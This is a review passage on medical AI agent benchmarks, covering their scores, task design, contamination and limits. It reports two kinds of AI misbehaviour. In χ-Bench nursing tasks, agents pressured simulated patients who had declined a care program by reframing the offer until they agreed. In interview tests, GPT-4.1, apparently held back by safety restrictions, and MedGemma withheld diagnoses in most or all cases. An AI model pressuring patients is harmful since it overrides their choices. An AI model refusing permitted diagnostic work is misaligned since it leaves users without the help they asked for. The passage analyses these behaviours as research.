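MedQA's missing treatment label is more debatable, because many of its questions ask for the best treatment. Liu and colleagues count only what they consider a benchmark's main purposes, and they say their counts are not a calibrated measure of breadth. Anyone choosing a benchmark should still redo the classification with their own list of jobs, which takes an afternoon for a handful of benchmarks.

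### Filling the gaps in treatment and administration

*PhysicianBench* covers part of what HealthAgentBench leaves out. Liu and colleagues label it for diagnosis, treatment and communication. The best agent on its leaderboard, GPT-5.5, passed an average of 46.3% of tasks over three runs, and passed 28.0% of tasks in all three runs.

Benchmarks barely covered administrative work until 2026, although hospitals are already buying AI for it. The Peterson Health Technology Institute devoted a workshop in January 2026 to medical billing and prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. According to the institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), AI adoption is accelerating in both.

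Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) chose the tasks in *HealthAdminBench* after observing administrative staff at work for more than 100 hours. "We watched them toggle between systems, chase down documents," Bedi says in Stanford Medicine's *The 1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026). The benchmark reproduces this work with four simulated websites: an EHR, two insurers' portals and a fax system. The agent sees the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, because many real administrative systems have no API.

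Of the 135 tasks, 60 cover prior authorization, 60 cover denied claims and 15 cover orders for medical equipment. In a typical hard task, the agent finds a patient's diagnosis code and notes in the EHR, fills in the insurer's form, attaches the notes, submits the request and records the result in the EHR. In some equipment orders, a document is missing or invalid and the agent should stop.

Bedi and colleagues broke the tasks into 1,698 subtasks. Fixed rules check 1,177 of these, and a language model judges the other 521, mostly free-text notes. An agent passes a task only if it passes every subtask. Two hospital billing experts each reviewed 40 tasks. They corrected terminology and pointed out missing steps, such as an eligibility check, and the team then made the same corrections in similar tasks. The equipment orders had no such review.

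The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's software for operating a computer, completed 36.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's equivalent completed 26.7% but had the highest success rate on subtasks, 82.8%. Agents often avoided downloading and uploading files. They also forgot details from the EHR by the time they reached the insurer's form, even though they had a scratchpad for notes.

By June 2026 the best reported score had risen to 51.9%, according to Steel.dev's leaderboard, *HealthAdminBench* (2026). Two newer Claude models reached this score in Anthropic's own version of the test, which included extra instructions for each portal. Anthropic warns against comparing the result with published scores. The older Opus 4.6 also scored 51.9% in a simple harness when it received a structured list of the buttons and fields on each page, but it scored 14.8% in the same harness with screenshots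 alone. The increase since spring may therefore be due as much to the setup as to the models.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the administrative process, including the insurer's side. Its 75 tasks are divided equally among three roles, in which the agent requests authorization for a hospital, reviews such requests for an insurer, or works as a nurse who contacts patients and writes care plans. The agent has a handbook of 1,290 documents on procedures and medical policy, and 87 tools for operating 20 simulated applications. It can't undo a step it has submitted or take back a case it has handed on.

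The team generated most of the material automatically. A program picked how each case should end, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the patient chart and other documents leading to that ending. This produced 523 candidate tasks. Automatic checks removed those that had an expected action no policy supported or lacked a single valid end state, leaving 172. A person then worked through each case in the simulator, and at least one practising healthcare worker and five of the authors reviewed it. The team selected 75 of these cases for quality and variety.

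They tested 30 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 28.0% of the tasks on average and 18.7% in all three attempts. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

Two variations make the test more like a real office. In one, an agent had to clear a queue of 25 cases in a single session. The two systems tested passed about 4%, down from 24.4% and 20.9% on separate cases, because they opened many cases at once and finished few. A benchmark of isolated cases can therefore cover every type of office task without measuring how hard it is to do them one after another. In the other variation, one agent played the hospital and another the insurer, and a run passed only if both did everything right. On 23 tasks, the pass rate fell from 30.4% to zero.

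The nursing tasks also involve communication. In 337 of the 5,886 failed runs, a simulated patient declined to join a care program and the agent kept reframing the offer until the patient said yes. This failure might not show up in a check of the final record.

One weakness is that a Claude model wrote the cases and Claude also judged the free text. When Chen and colleagues had GLM-5.2 rejudge three of the systems instead of Claude, the score of the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while that of GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%. Opus 4.6's lead may therefore be partly due to the judge. However, a healthcare worker who checked nine of its runs agreed with the Claude judge on 66 of 69 decisions.

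Bedi and colleagues publish a table comparing nine benchmarks on four features, and only HealthAdminBench has all four. Chen and colleagues' table compares 29 benchmarks on nine features, and only χ-Bench has all nine. These tables help readers find benchmarks but are a poor basis for ranking them.

### Keeping answers out of reach

A test item doesn't measure an agent's ability if the agent can look up the answer during the test or recall it from its training data.

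In ClinicalAgent Bench, one agent found the answer to a test question while searching the literature. The question, from PubMedQA, asks whether a certain type of small liver cancer counts as clinically early cancer. PubMedQA takes its questions from research articles, and this one is an article's title. The agent's search returned that article, and the agent read off the correct answer, "no". Another agent phrased its search differently, missed the article and guessed "maybe".

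Liao and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that their agent writes better queries, and finding the right article is also useful to a doctor. But the item counts towards knowledge and reasoning, and here it tested search. The agents can also use Google, which could lead them to a published answer key. Benchmark builders need to block the source articles if they want to test reasoning, and should call the dimension "search" if that is what they want to test.

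The precautions in HealthAgentBench prevent this kind of lookup, but they can't remove what a model learned in training. Some of the benchmark's data, including the pathology slides with marked tumor areas, have been public for years. The chest X-ray reports are probably safer, because researchers need credentials to download them. Altering the data also helps, since the errors planted for the auditing tasks aren't in the original database, but a model that had memorized the original values could find the errors by comparison.

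Training a model on some of a benchmark's tasks can raise its score on the rest. Bedi and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on worked examples of 100 of their tasks and tested it on the remaining 35. It passed 40%, up from 17%, and beat the best commercial model by 14 percentage points. They conclude that a little training on administrative work helps a lot, but the model may partly have learned its way around the four simulated websites that the training and test tasks share. A test on an unfamiliar insurer's portal would separate the two explanations. The test set is also small, so the gain amounts to only eight more passes.

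The team has released its tasks and environments, so any developer can now repeat this training, on purpose or by accident. The usual defence is to keep some tasks private. If the private tasks resemble the public ones, a much higher score on the public set suggests that public tasks leaked into training. But outsiders can't check the private tasks for mistakes.

Generated tasks take less work to replace. In the auditing tasks, a program inserts errors using a fixed random seed, so changing the seed would produce new errors and a new answer key. The generator behind χ-Bench could also produce new cases, although each would still need a human walkthrough and review.

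### Many similar tasks or a few representative ones

Several datasets in ClinicalAgent Bench have about a thousand questions each, while HealthAgentBench has at most ten tasks in a category. Much of the difference is due to the time and money each task takes. A model can answer a multiple-choice question in seconds, but some HealthAgentBench tasks took agents more than half an hour, and running Opus 5.5 cost about $4.70 per task. At that price, a thousand tasks would cost about $4,700 for each agent tested.

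The margin of error is about 3 percentage points with a thousand independent questions and about 32 with ten tasks. But a thousand questions about single images don't test whether an agent can correct a report. If money is short, a few tasks in each of several workflows are more useful than many in one, as long as nobody draws strong conclusions from the score in a single category.

Better precision requires new patients and new questions, because a task that happens to suit one agent will suit it every time the task is run. The three attempts per task in χ-Bench show how consistent an agent is, but they don't correct for this.

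The term "representative" also needs a definition. Liu and colleagues use it for tasks that span different diseases and levels of difficulty, while Chen and colleagues use it for a varied selection of long cases. Neither team chose tasks by how often the work occurs. A hospital can correct for this by weighting each category by its share of the hospital's workload before comparing agents.

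## Testing medical knowledge, reasoning and the reading of clinical text

ClinicalAgent Bench tests knowledge and reasoning with the first four datasets in the table below, and data understanding with the last three. The examples are fictional, and the last column gives the metric researchers normally use for such tasks.

| Dataset | What the agent gets | Example | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
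| MedQA | A patient's story with answer options, from medical licensing exams | A man has chest pain and a slow pulse. Which artery has the blockage? | Share correct |
| MMLU | A short exam question with four options; the full collection covers 57 subjects | Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy? | Share correct |
| BioASQ | A question about biomedical research | Which gene is faulty in cystic fibrosis? | Share correct for single facts, F1 for lists |
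| PubMedQA | A research question to answer with yes, no or maybe, normally with the study's abstract | Does chewing gum after bowel surgery shorten the hospital stay? | Share correct |
| MedMentions | The abstract of a research article | Find every medical term in "Furosemide can cause hypokalaemia." | F1 |
| emrQA | A clinical note and a question | What dose of metoprolol did the patient go home on? | Word overlap with the reference answer |
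| LongHealthQA | Several patients' files and a question with answer options | Which came first, the biopsy, the CT scan or the transfusion? | Share correct |

F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the agent's terms that are right and recall (R) is the share of the right terms that the agent found. If a text contains four medical terms and the agent lists three, two of them correctly, then P is 2/3, R is 1/2 and F1 is 0.57. MedMentions has more than 350,000 marked terms in about 4,000 abstracts, or roughly 80 per abstract, so an agent that lists only the clinically important terms will have low recall and therefore a low F1.

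Liao and colleagues report one percentage per dataset without naming the metric. This hardly matters for multiple-choice questions, but in emrQA the answers "50 mg" and "The patient went home on 50 mg of metoprolol" could get different scores. A model reviews the agent's attempts, and in one prompt the team instructs it to ask for shorter answers even when a long one is correct, so wordy answers probably lost points.

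### What tools added in 2024

Liao and colleagues ran Qwen2-72B, an open model from 2024, in several setups. The model alone just answered the question. As an agent without tools, it also saw one worked example and could plan and think in separate steps. With tools, it used ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and tool calls.

| Dataset | Model alone | Agent without tools | Agent with tools (ReAct) |
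|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 71.25 | 72.51 | 72.43 |
| MMLU | 84.48 | 85.45 | 85.67 |
| BioASQ | 82.85 | 81.07 | 85.38 |
| PubMedQA | 53.00 | 37.40 | 62.40 |
| *Knowledge and reasoning, average* | 72.90 | 69.11 | 76.47 |
| MedMentions | 29.20 | 24.43 | 42.11 |
| emrQA | 42.89 | 52.09 | 55.02 |
| LongHealthQA | 79.75 | 81.00 | 62.75 |
| *Data understanding, average* | 50.61 | 52.51 | 53.29 |

Tools made almost no difference on MedQA and MMLU. An exam question already contains the facts about the patient, so the agent can only look up general medical knowledge, most of which a large model can produce without tools. The ReAct agent often answered such questions without calling a tool.

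With tools, the agent's PubMedQA score rose by 25 points, which accounts for about 85% of the rise in the average for knowledge and reasoning. But the benchmark appears to leave out the abstract that normally comes with each PubMedQA question, so the tools mainly helped the agent recover the missing information. One agent, for example, solved a liver cancer item by finding the source article. The gain is only 9 points when measured against the model alone, which did much better than the agent without tools.

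Tools raised the MedMentions score because one of them is a ready-made program that extracts biomedical terms from text, which is the task being tested. The agent has to recognise that it should call the program, but after that the score depends largely on how good the program is. On emrQA, tools added only 3 points. The worked example and the separate thinking steps had already added 9, possibly because the example showed the model how short an answer should be.

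On LongHealthQA, the agent scored 18 points lower with tools than without them, most likely because of how it read the records. Without tools, the model presumably had the full text in its prompt, since it could hardly have scored 81% otherwise. With tools, the agent received the records as uploaded files and searched them with a program that cuts text into chunks and returns those that best match a query.

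This method suits some LongHealthQA questions badly. Besides single facts, the questions cover the order of events and things that are absent from the record. The agent may need three chunks, each with a date, to put a biopsy, a scan and a transfusion in order. It needs the whole record to establish that a patient never had a transfusion. The team also added other patients' files, which makes searching harder because the best match for "transfusion" may come from the wrong patient's file.

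Poor tool choice explains less of the loss. Liao and colleagues counted how often agents chose a tool that could not work, such as a database query when there was no database. The ReAct agent's rate was 8.7% on LongHealthQA but 12.4% on emrQA, where its score still rose. The CRITIC agent, which often needs few tool calls, scored 75.50% on the long records, the best result of any agent with tools. The team's own agent, ReflecTool, reached 68.00% at most.

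The average score for data understanding barely rose, from 52.51 to 53.29, because the gain on MedMentions and the loss on LongHealthQA almost cancelled out. A developer who saw only this average could wrongly conclude that tools don't matter for reading clinical text.

Long records are also less of an obstacle than they were. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, list five models that accept about a million tokens, so a 22,000-token record would take up about 2% of the available space. Today's agents could simply read all of it. Builders who want to test searching need much longer records. (ClinicalAgent Bench also has a version of these questions with the answer removed from the record, which counts towards trustworthiness.)

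### Where current models stand

MedQA was already saturated in early 2025, and it still doesn't separate the best models. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 14 models in September 2026, though none from the Claude or Gemini families. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied for first place with 94.7%. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores between 78.32% and 96.86% for 15 combinations of a language model and a reasoning setting. The best combination got 40 of the 1,273 questions wrong. At this level the margin of error is about one percentage point, so most differences between leading models could be due to chance.

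Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 questions that may refer to a picture missing from the text version, although they didn't check whether answering them requires the picture. The best configuration made 40 errors in total, so it answered at least 68 of the flagged questions correctly without seeing a picture.

MedQA can still separate small models from large ones. Across all four of Nananukul and Kejriwal's question sets, the smaller model from each developer scored 8.7 points below the larger one on average. This helps hospitals that must keep patient data on their own computers and so must choose among small models. MedBullets, a set of exam-style cases posted online since April 2022, separates models better, with scores from 57.4% to 89.1%. PubMedQA hardly separates them. With the abstracts supplied, all 14 models scored between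 74.8% and 81.6%, although the smallest has 4 billion parameters and the largest 1.6 trillion. The border between "no" and "maybe" is partly a matter of judgment, which may keep even very good models from scoring much higher.

High scores also depend on the answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge the free-text answers, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models with special medical training lost the most. Part of the fall may be due to the questions themselves, since a question that asks for the best of four treatments can have several defensible answers without the list. Free-text answers are still closer to clinical practice, where doctors don't get a list of options. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports that models sometimes pick the right option even when key parts of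 the question are missing.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, which suggests that they had seen many of them in training. However, their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory seems to explain less of it than the reconstructions alone would imply.

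### Recalling facts and reasoning about a patient

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, distinguish two abilities that exam scores tend to mix. Knowledge recall means retrieving and correctly applying medical facts that don't depend on a particular patient. Clinical reasoning means combining one patient's findings, following them over time and making decisions under uncertainty. For example, knowing that low potassium can disturb the heart rhythm is recall, whereas working out why Maria Keller's potassium fell from 4.1 in March to 3.2 today is reasoning. That may require her drug list, her recent illnesses and a test nobody has ordered yet.

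Researchers classify the same dataset differently. Liao and colleagues use MedQA to test reasoning and the other three exam and research sets to test knowledge. Fan and colleagues count MedQA questions from Step 1 of the US licensing exam, which covers basic science, as recall, and those from Steps 2 and 3, which cover patient care, as reasoning. Each group makes up roughly half of MedQA.

To see whether the two abilities come apart, the team trained several versions of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on equal amounts of text. One version of each saw only didactic material, such as textbook passages and questions about facts. Another saw only clinical cases, and three more saw mixtures. Some of the clinical cases came from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, with later information hidden so that the model had to decide with what the staff knew at the time. These are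 the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Trained on didactic material | Trained on clinical cases |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Step 1 | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| MedQA, Steps 2 and 3 | 57.1% | 57.6% |
| Main diagnosis, from the hospital record | 76% | 83% |
| Hospital service for the patient, from the record | 59% | 73% |
| Where the patient goes after discharge, from the record | 26% | 52% |

The two versions score almost the same on MedQA, even on the questions that supposedly need reasoning, but their scores differ clearly on the tasks based on hospital records. A developer who relied on MedQA would have thought the two kinds of training equally good.

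However, the record tasks and the clinical training cases both come from MIMIC-III, so the version trained on those cases may have learned how that hospital writes its notes and where it usually sends its patients. Testing on another hospital's records would show how much of the advantage comes from reasoning. The models are also very small by current standards, and larger ones may apply textbook knowledge to decisions more easily.

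Fan and colleagues call the problem a "knowing-doing gap", meaning that the model acquires knowledge but fails to apply it. This gap seems to explain only some of the errors. In their error analysis, missing or wrong knowledge caused about 70% of the errors on exam questions, whichever material the model had learned from.

The study's most useful idea for benchmark builders is to rate each question separately for how much knowledge and how much reasoning it demands. Training on clinical cases helped most on questions that demanded a lot of both, where accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 48.3% for the didactic version. The didactic version did slightly better on questions that demanded little of either, so labelling the whole dataset as "reasoning" would have hidden where each kind of training helped.

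### Turning exam questions into interviews

AgentClinic, the benchmark with simulated patients, resembles the practical exams in which medical students question and examine actors. Schmidgall and colleagues used GPT-4 to divide the contents of each MedQA case among four roles, and then checked the cases by hand. Language models play all four:

- The doctor is the model under test. It starts with a brief instruction, such as to evaluate a patient with chest pain, palpitations and shortness of breath.
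- The patient knows the symptoms and medical history but not the diagnosis.
- The measurement agent has the examination findings and test results. If the doctor asks for an electrocardiogram, it reports what the recording shows.
- The moderator has the correct diagnosis and decides whether the doctor's final answer names the same disease.

The doctor has 20 turns, and each question or test request uses one. It then has to give a diagnosis in its own words, with no list of options. Besides the MedQA cases, the benchmark has cases from hospital records in MIMIC-IV, cases with images, and sets covering nine specialties and seven languages.

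| Doctor | MedQA cases | MIMIC-IV cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 42.9% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 58.3% | 38.1% |
| Three human physicians | 54% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 51.6% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5% | 13.5% |

GPT-4 scored 86.1% on written licensing questions, according to Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*. A model's written score poorly predicted its interview score. Schmidgall and colleagues conclude on their project page that static tests "dramatically overestimate clinical competence".

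That conclusion is probably too strong, because the interview both requires the model to find the information and removes the answer options. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, removing the options alone lowered scores by about 31 points on average, close to GPT-4's drop of 35 in the interview. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but much of GPT-4's drop may come from losing the options. A run with the full written case and no options would separate the two effects, and anyone building an interview test should include one.

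Finding information does matter, though. Schmidgall and colleagues checked a sample of GPT-4's conversations and found that it had obtained 67% of the relevant facts overall, with 72% in the cases it got right and 63% in those it got wrong. When it had only 10 turns, its accuracy fell to 25%, partly because it often gave no diagnosis. Raising the usual limit to 30 turns didn't help, and it scored 43%, perhaps because the longer conversation was harder to process.

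The simulation itself adds some difficulty. The three physicians scored 54%, well below the 87% that Schmidgall and colleagues cite for human experts on the written questions. Three people are too few to show whether doctors beat models, but their low score suggests that the interviews are hard for reasons other than a lack of medical skill. Clinicians who read 20 of the conversations rated the patient's realism at 6.7 out of 10. They said that patients talked too much and repeated the doctor's questions, and that the measurement agent sometimes left out values. The score also depends on which model plays the patient. GPT-4 as the doctor scored 52% when GPT-4 also played the patient and 46% when the patient was Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model.

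Later teams have tried to control the patient more tightly. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes an interview test in which the patient is not allowed to add symptoms or findings that the case doesn't support.

AgentClinic can also instruct the doctor or the patient to act on one of 23 biases. A patient may, for example, be convinced by online reading that the symptoms mean cancer. GPT-4's accuracy fell by at most 4 points, perhaps partly because it didn't always follow the instruction. It openly refused in 25 of 215 conversations about gender bias. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a cognitive bias, such as fixating on a recent patient's diagnosis.

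### Notes that carry over between patients

Schmidgall and colleagues also tested several aids for the doctor, including web search, textbook search and a notebook that carries over from one patient to the next. With the notebook, Llama 3's accuracy rose from about 21% to 41%. GPT-3.5 got worse with every aid. The paper describes GPT-4 as improving with most of them, but its best score with an aid was 43.9%, below its 51.6% in the main comparison. The baseline for these tests was apparently lower, so these scores are best compared only with each other.

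The notebook's gain also needs careful interpretation. After each case, the software compares the diagnosis with the answer key. If the diagnosis is right, the model writes down what worked and can retrieve that note for a similar case. A hospital agent would rarely get a confirmed diagnosis so quickly. The notes may also teach the model how to handle the simulation, for instance to commit to a diagnosis before its turns run out. One note quoted in the paper is a basic medical reminder that the timing and onset of symptoms can be informative.

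Carrying notes from one case to the next also means the cases are no longer independent, so their order can affect the score and the usual margin of error may be too small. Benchmark builders who allow a notebook should run the cases in several orders and also report a score with an empty notebook.

### Newer models in the same interviews

The AgentClinic paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026, but its main results come from models from 2023 and 2024. Its findings on turn limits, simulated patients and biases are based largely on GPT-4.

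Liu, Carrero and colleagues tested newer models, mostly from 2025, on 214 of the MedQA cases. Llama 4 scored 51.4%. The team then ran it inside OpenManus, an open-source agent system with web search and other tools, and instructed the agent to act as a physician's assistant and use tools when unsure. The agent scored 60.3%, but the gain was not statistically significant, and it used more than ten times as many tokens as Llama 4 alone.

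GPT-4.1 scored only 1.4% on the same cases. It beat Llama 4 by 28.8% to 23.2% on a set of hard written questions, so it did not lack medical knowledge. Liu, Carrero and colleagues attribute its poor results to safety restrictions. In the interviews with images, GPT-4.1 reached the turn limit without giving a diagnosis in more than 90% of cases. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, never gave a diagnosis in any interview. A missing diagnosis is a failure if the agent's job is to diagnose, but it needs a different fix from a wrong one, so interview tests should report the two separately.

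## Testing work with medical images

By "multimodal", Liao and colleagues mainly mean medical images made by different methods, such as X-ray, CT and MRI. The multimodal dimension of ClinicalAgent Bench consists of three datasets, in which each question comes with a flat picture. The example questions here are invented:

| Dataset | Full collection | Questions used | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
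| VQA-RAD | Radiology images with questions from clinicians | 451 | Is the heart enlarged? | Free text |
| SLAKE | 642 images with 14,028 questions | 1,061 | Which organ contains the bright spot? | Free text |
| OmniMedVQA | 118,010 images from 73 older datasets, covering 12 imaging methods | 1,000 | Is this picture from a CT, an MRI or an ultrasound? | Multiple choice |

(The paper gives 451 as the number of VQA-RAD images, but its percentages fit 451 questions.)

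Other benchmarks use much larger images. In HealthAgentBench, Liu and colleagues give agents chest CT scans of 200 to 700 slices, knee MRI scans in three planes, and pathology slides that average about 100,000 by 100,000 pixels. MedBench's multimodal track also includes scanned documents, where the agent mostly has to read text.

### When a text model delegates the seeing

The main agents in ClinicalAgent Bench run on Qwen2, a family of text-only models, so they rely on three tools that take an image and return only text. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, answers the agent's questions about the image. MiniCPM does the same but has no medical specialisation. MedCaptioner writes a structured description without needing a question.

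HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B alone averaged 66.24 on the three datasets, while the best agent that could call it averaged only 63.74, even though the agent's own model is about ten times larger.

| System | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | OmniMedVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B alone | 53.65 | 52.97 | 92.10 | 66.24 |
| ReflecTool agent, Qwen2-72B | 57.21 | 48.82 | about 85.2 | 63.74 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 alone | about 48.8 | 47.12 | 73.70 | 56.53 |
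| ReAct agent, Qwen2-72B | about 50.1 | 46.01 | 73.00 | 56.37 |

A script that sent every question to HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and returned its answer would have scored about 66. The agent's planning and reflection raised the score by almost 4 points on VQA-RAD but lowered it by about 4 on SLAKE and 7 on OmniMedVQA.

An invented example shows how an agent can do worse than its own tool. In a multiple-choice question, the options for what a brain scan shows are a cyst, an abscess, a tumor or a bleed. The agent leaves out the options and sends the tool only the query "What abnormality does this image show?" The tool replies that there is a round lesion with a bright rim, which fits both an abscess and a tumor, and the agent guesses wrong. The tool might have picked the right answer if it had been given the four options. An agent can also call the weaker tool, or get two conflicting replies and be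 unable to inspect the image itself. The ReAct agent's scores are close to those of MiniCPM alone, so it may often have relied on the weaker tool.

The dimension therefore measures both how well the tool reads images and how well the agent chooses a tool, words the question and interprets the reply. The model named on the leaderboard may contribute little to the score. One version of ReflecTool scored 61.91 with Qwen2-7B and 62.70 with Qwen2-72B. The ReAct agent gained more from the larger model, rising from 49.47 to 56.37, but still scored well below HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B alone.

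Two extra runs would help separate these skills. In one, the tool answers the original questions without the agent, which gives a baseline the agent should beat. In the other, the agent gets a radiologist's written description instead of the image. If the agent still fails, better image reading would not fix the failure. Many current models accept images directly, but the same problem arises whenever an agent calls a specialised program, for example to outline a tumour.

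### Questions that don't need the picture

Even a model that accepts images may answer without using them. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested for this with picture quizzes from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each multiple-choice question has a short case description and one or more images. The team ran the questions as published and then again with the images removed:

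| Model | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% |

GPT-5 lost less than 4 points on the JAMA questions when the images were removed. The small drop isn't necessarily a fault in the model, since a good doctor can also make many diagnoses from a detailed case description. But if a benchmark counts such questions as tests of image reading, models will get credit for a skill they hardly used.

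The next test used 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many had text as bare as "What is the diagnosis?" Without the images, GPT-5 still answered 37.7% correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is the better response here even though it lowers the score.

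The answer options probably gave some of the clues. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to chance level, exactly 20%. Question writers usually choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right one may stand out as the option most similar to the others. A model may also have seen the published question in training and remember its options. With the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. So the model does use the image, and much of the difficulty of the original questions comes from telling similar diagnoses apart.

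A test that shuffled the answer options is less convincing. GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points without images and rose by 4.6 points with them. Gu and colleagues take the fall as a sign that models rely on the position of the answers, but suggest that the rise may be due to chance. With 175 questions, the margin of error is about 8 points, so both changes could be due to chance.

The team also took 40 questions and swapped in an image that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that simply recalled the old answers would have scored close to zero on the new versions, so these models did respond to the images about half the time. The rest of the drop may come from memory or from new images that are harder to read, as the researchers acknowledge. They could narrow this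 down by counting how often each model stuck to the old answer. (Swapped images can also serve as a test for hallucination.)

Three clinicians also rated each benchmark on ten scales. They gave OmniMedVQA low ratings for both the reasoning and the visual skill it demands. VQA-RAD requires the image but little reasoning. Together, these two datasets make up two-thirds of the multimodal score in ClinicalAgent Bench. GPT-5 scored 87.4% on OmniMedVQA, below the 92.1% that Liao and colleagues report for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a far smaller model from 2024. The two teams may have used different samples, but a dataset on which the smaller model does this well is a poor measure of general skill with images.

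In June 2026 the cardiologist Eric Topol announced a paper in *Nature Medicine* that appears to be the final version of this study. Topol (2026) also names Claude 3.5, which the preprint did not test, so the published figures may differ from those above. All the named models were out of date by then, which seriously weakens any claim about what today's models can't do. Only a rerun on current models would settle that question.

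The objection matters less for the finding about the questions. If a 2025 model can answer most JAMA questions without the image, a stronger model probably can too. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the NEJM score rose by 14 points with images and by 30 without them. Part of the 30-point rise comes from GPT-4o's refusals, but better medical knowledge also makes it easier to answer from the text alone. Benchmark builders should therefore repeat the test without images for each new generation of models and report both scores.

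### From a chosen slice to a complete study

A question can require the image and still leave out most of a radiologist's work. Suppose a chest CT has 400 slices and a small nodule shows up on eight of them. Someone who builds a question from the clearest slice has already found the nodule. The model only has to name it, and the choice of slice hints that there is something to see.

With the complete scan, the agent has to search for nodules and reject everything that merely looks like one, such as a blood vessel cut crosswise, usually by following the structure through the neighbouring slices. Even a model that wrongly flags only 1% of normal slices would raise about four false alarms in this scan.

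*MedFlowBench*, a benchmark from the Technical University of Munich and partner institutions, tests this kind of search. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) describes how agents work on complete studies in software that specialists use, 3D Slicer for scans and QuPath for pathology slides. A program called MedOpenClaw connects the agent to the viewer. It offers a fixed list of actions, such as scrolling, zooming, changing the contrast and saving a view, and doesn't let the agent run its own code. The program logs each action and the state of the viewer, so a reviewer can replay where the agent looked.

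The agent submits an answer and evidence for it. In the brain tumor task, it names the diagnosis and gives the position of one slice in each of three directions that shows the tumor. The scorer has a hidden outline of the tumor and checks that all three positions fall within its extent. The lung task combines a CT with a PET scan, which shows how active the tissue is. The agent reports the tumor's location, two measures of its spread, its tissue type and its grade, each worth a fifth of the score. It must also mark a point inside the tumor. If that point or any of the three slices is wrong, the case scores zero. For pathology slides, the evidence is one or more points in the diseased tissue. When the task is to compare brain scans from two dates, the evidence is a set of yes/no statements about the lesions.

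No human or language model judges the evidence, so the scoring is cheap and repeatable. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had among the best results with the basic viewer:

| Task | Cases | Score for the answer | Score when the evidence must also be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing brain tumors on MRI | 495 | 73% | 73% |
| Describing lung tumors on PET/CT | 162 | 50% | 14% |
| Judging treatment response on brain MRI | 139 | 37% | 8% |
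| Classifying breast tissue slides | 113 | 34% | 15% |
| Finding cancer in lymph-node slides | 550 | 26% | 12% |

The lung results show why it is worth asking agents for evidence as well as answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro got half of the answers right but marked a point inside the tumor in only 21% of cases. It did best on tissue type, with 68% correct, although doctors normally need a biopsy to determine this. An agent can do fairly well on that question by always naming the most common type.

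In another test, the team limited the number of actions per case. With one action, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55% on its lung answers and found the tumor in 2% of cases. With ten, it scored 54% and found the tumor in 28%. The extra actions helped the agent find the tumor much more often but didn't improve its answers, so the answer score alone hardly measures how well it reads the scan.

However, the scores with evidence aren't comparable between tasks. Brain tumors in this dataset are fairly conspicuous and the agent only has to identify the right slices, whereas a lung tumor can be tiny and the agent must place a point on it. Some of the drop from 73% to 14% therefore comes from the rule and the size of the target.

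Operating the viewer also lowers some scores. When the team instead gave some models a single picture showing many slices in a grid, GPT-5.5's score with evidence rose from 66% to 79% on brain tumors and from 3% to 13% on lung tumors. On treatment response, however, GPT-5.5 answered only 1% of cases correctly with the grid, down from 33% in the viewer. Judging treatment response requires finding the same spot in scans from two dates, which is hard to do in a grid of small pictures.

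Specialised tools helped when a single call completed the task. With a program that outlines tumors automatically, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the lung tumor in 48% of cases, up from 21%, and its score with evidence rose from 14% to 22%. Agents did poorly on tasks with several dependent steps. To compare two scans, an agent can align them, apply the alignment and then display one over the other, but one agent completed this sequence in only three of ten runs on the same case.

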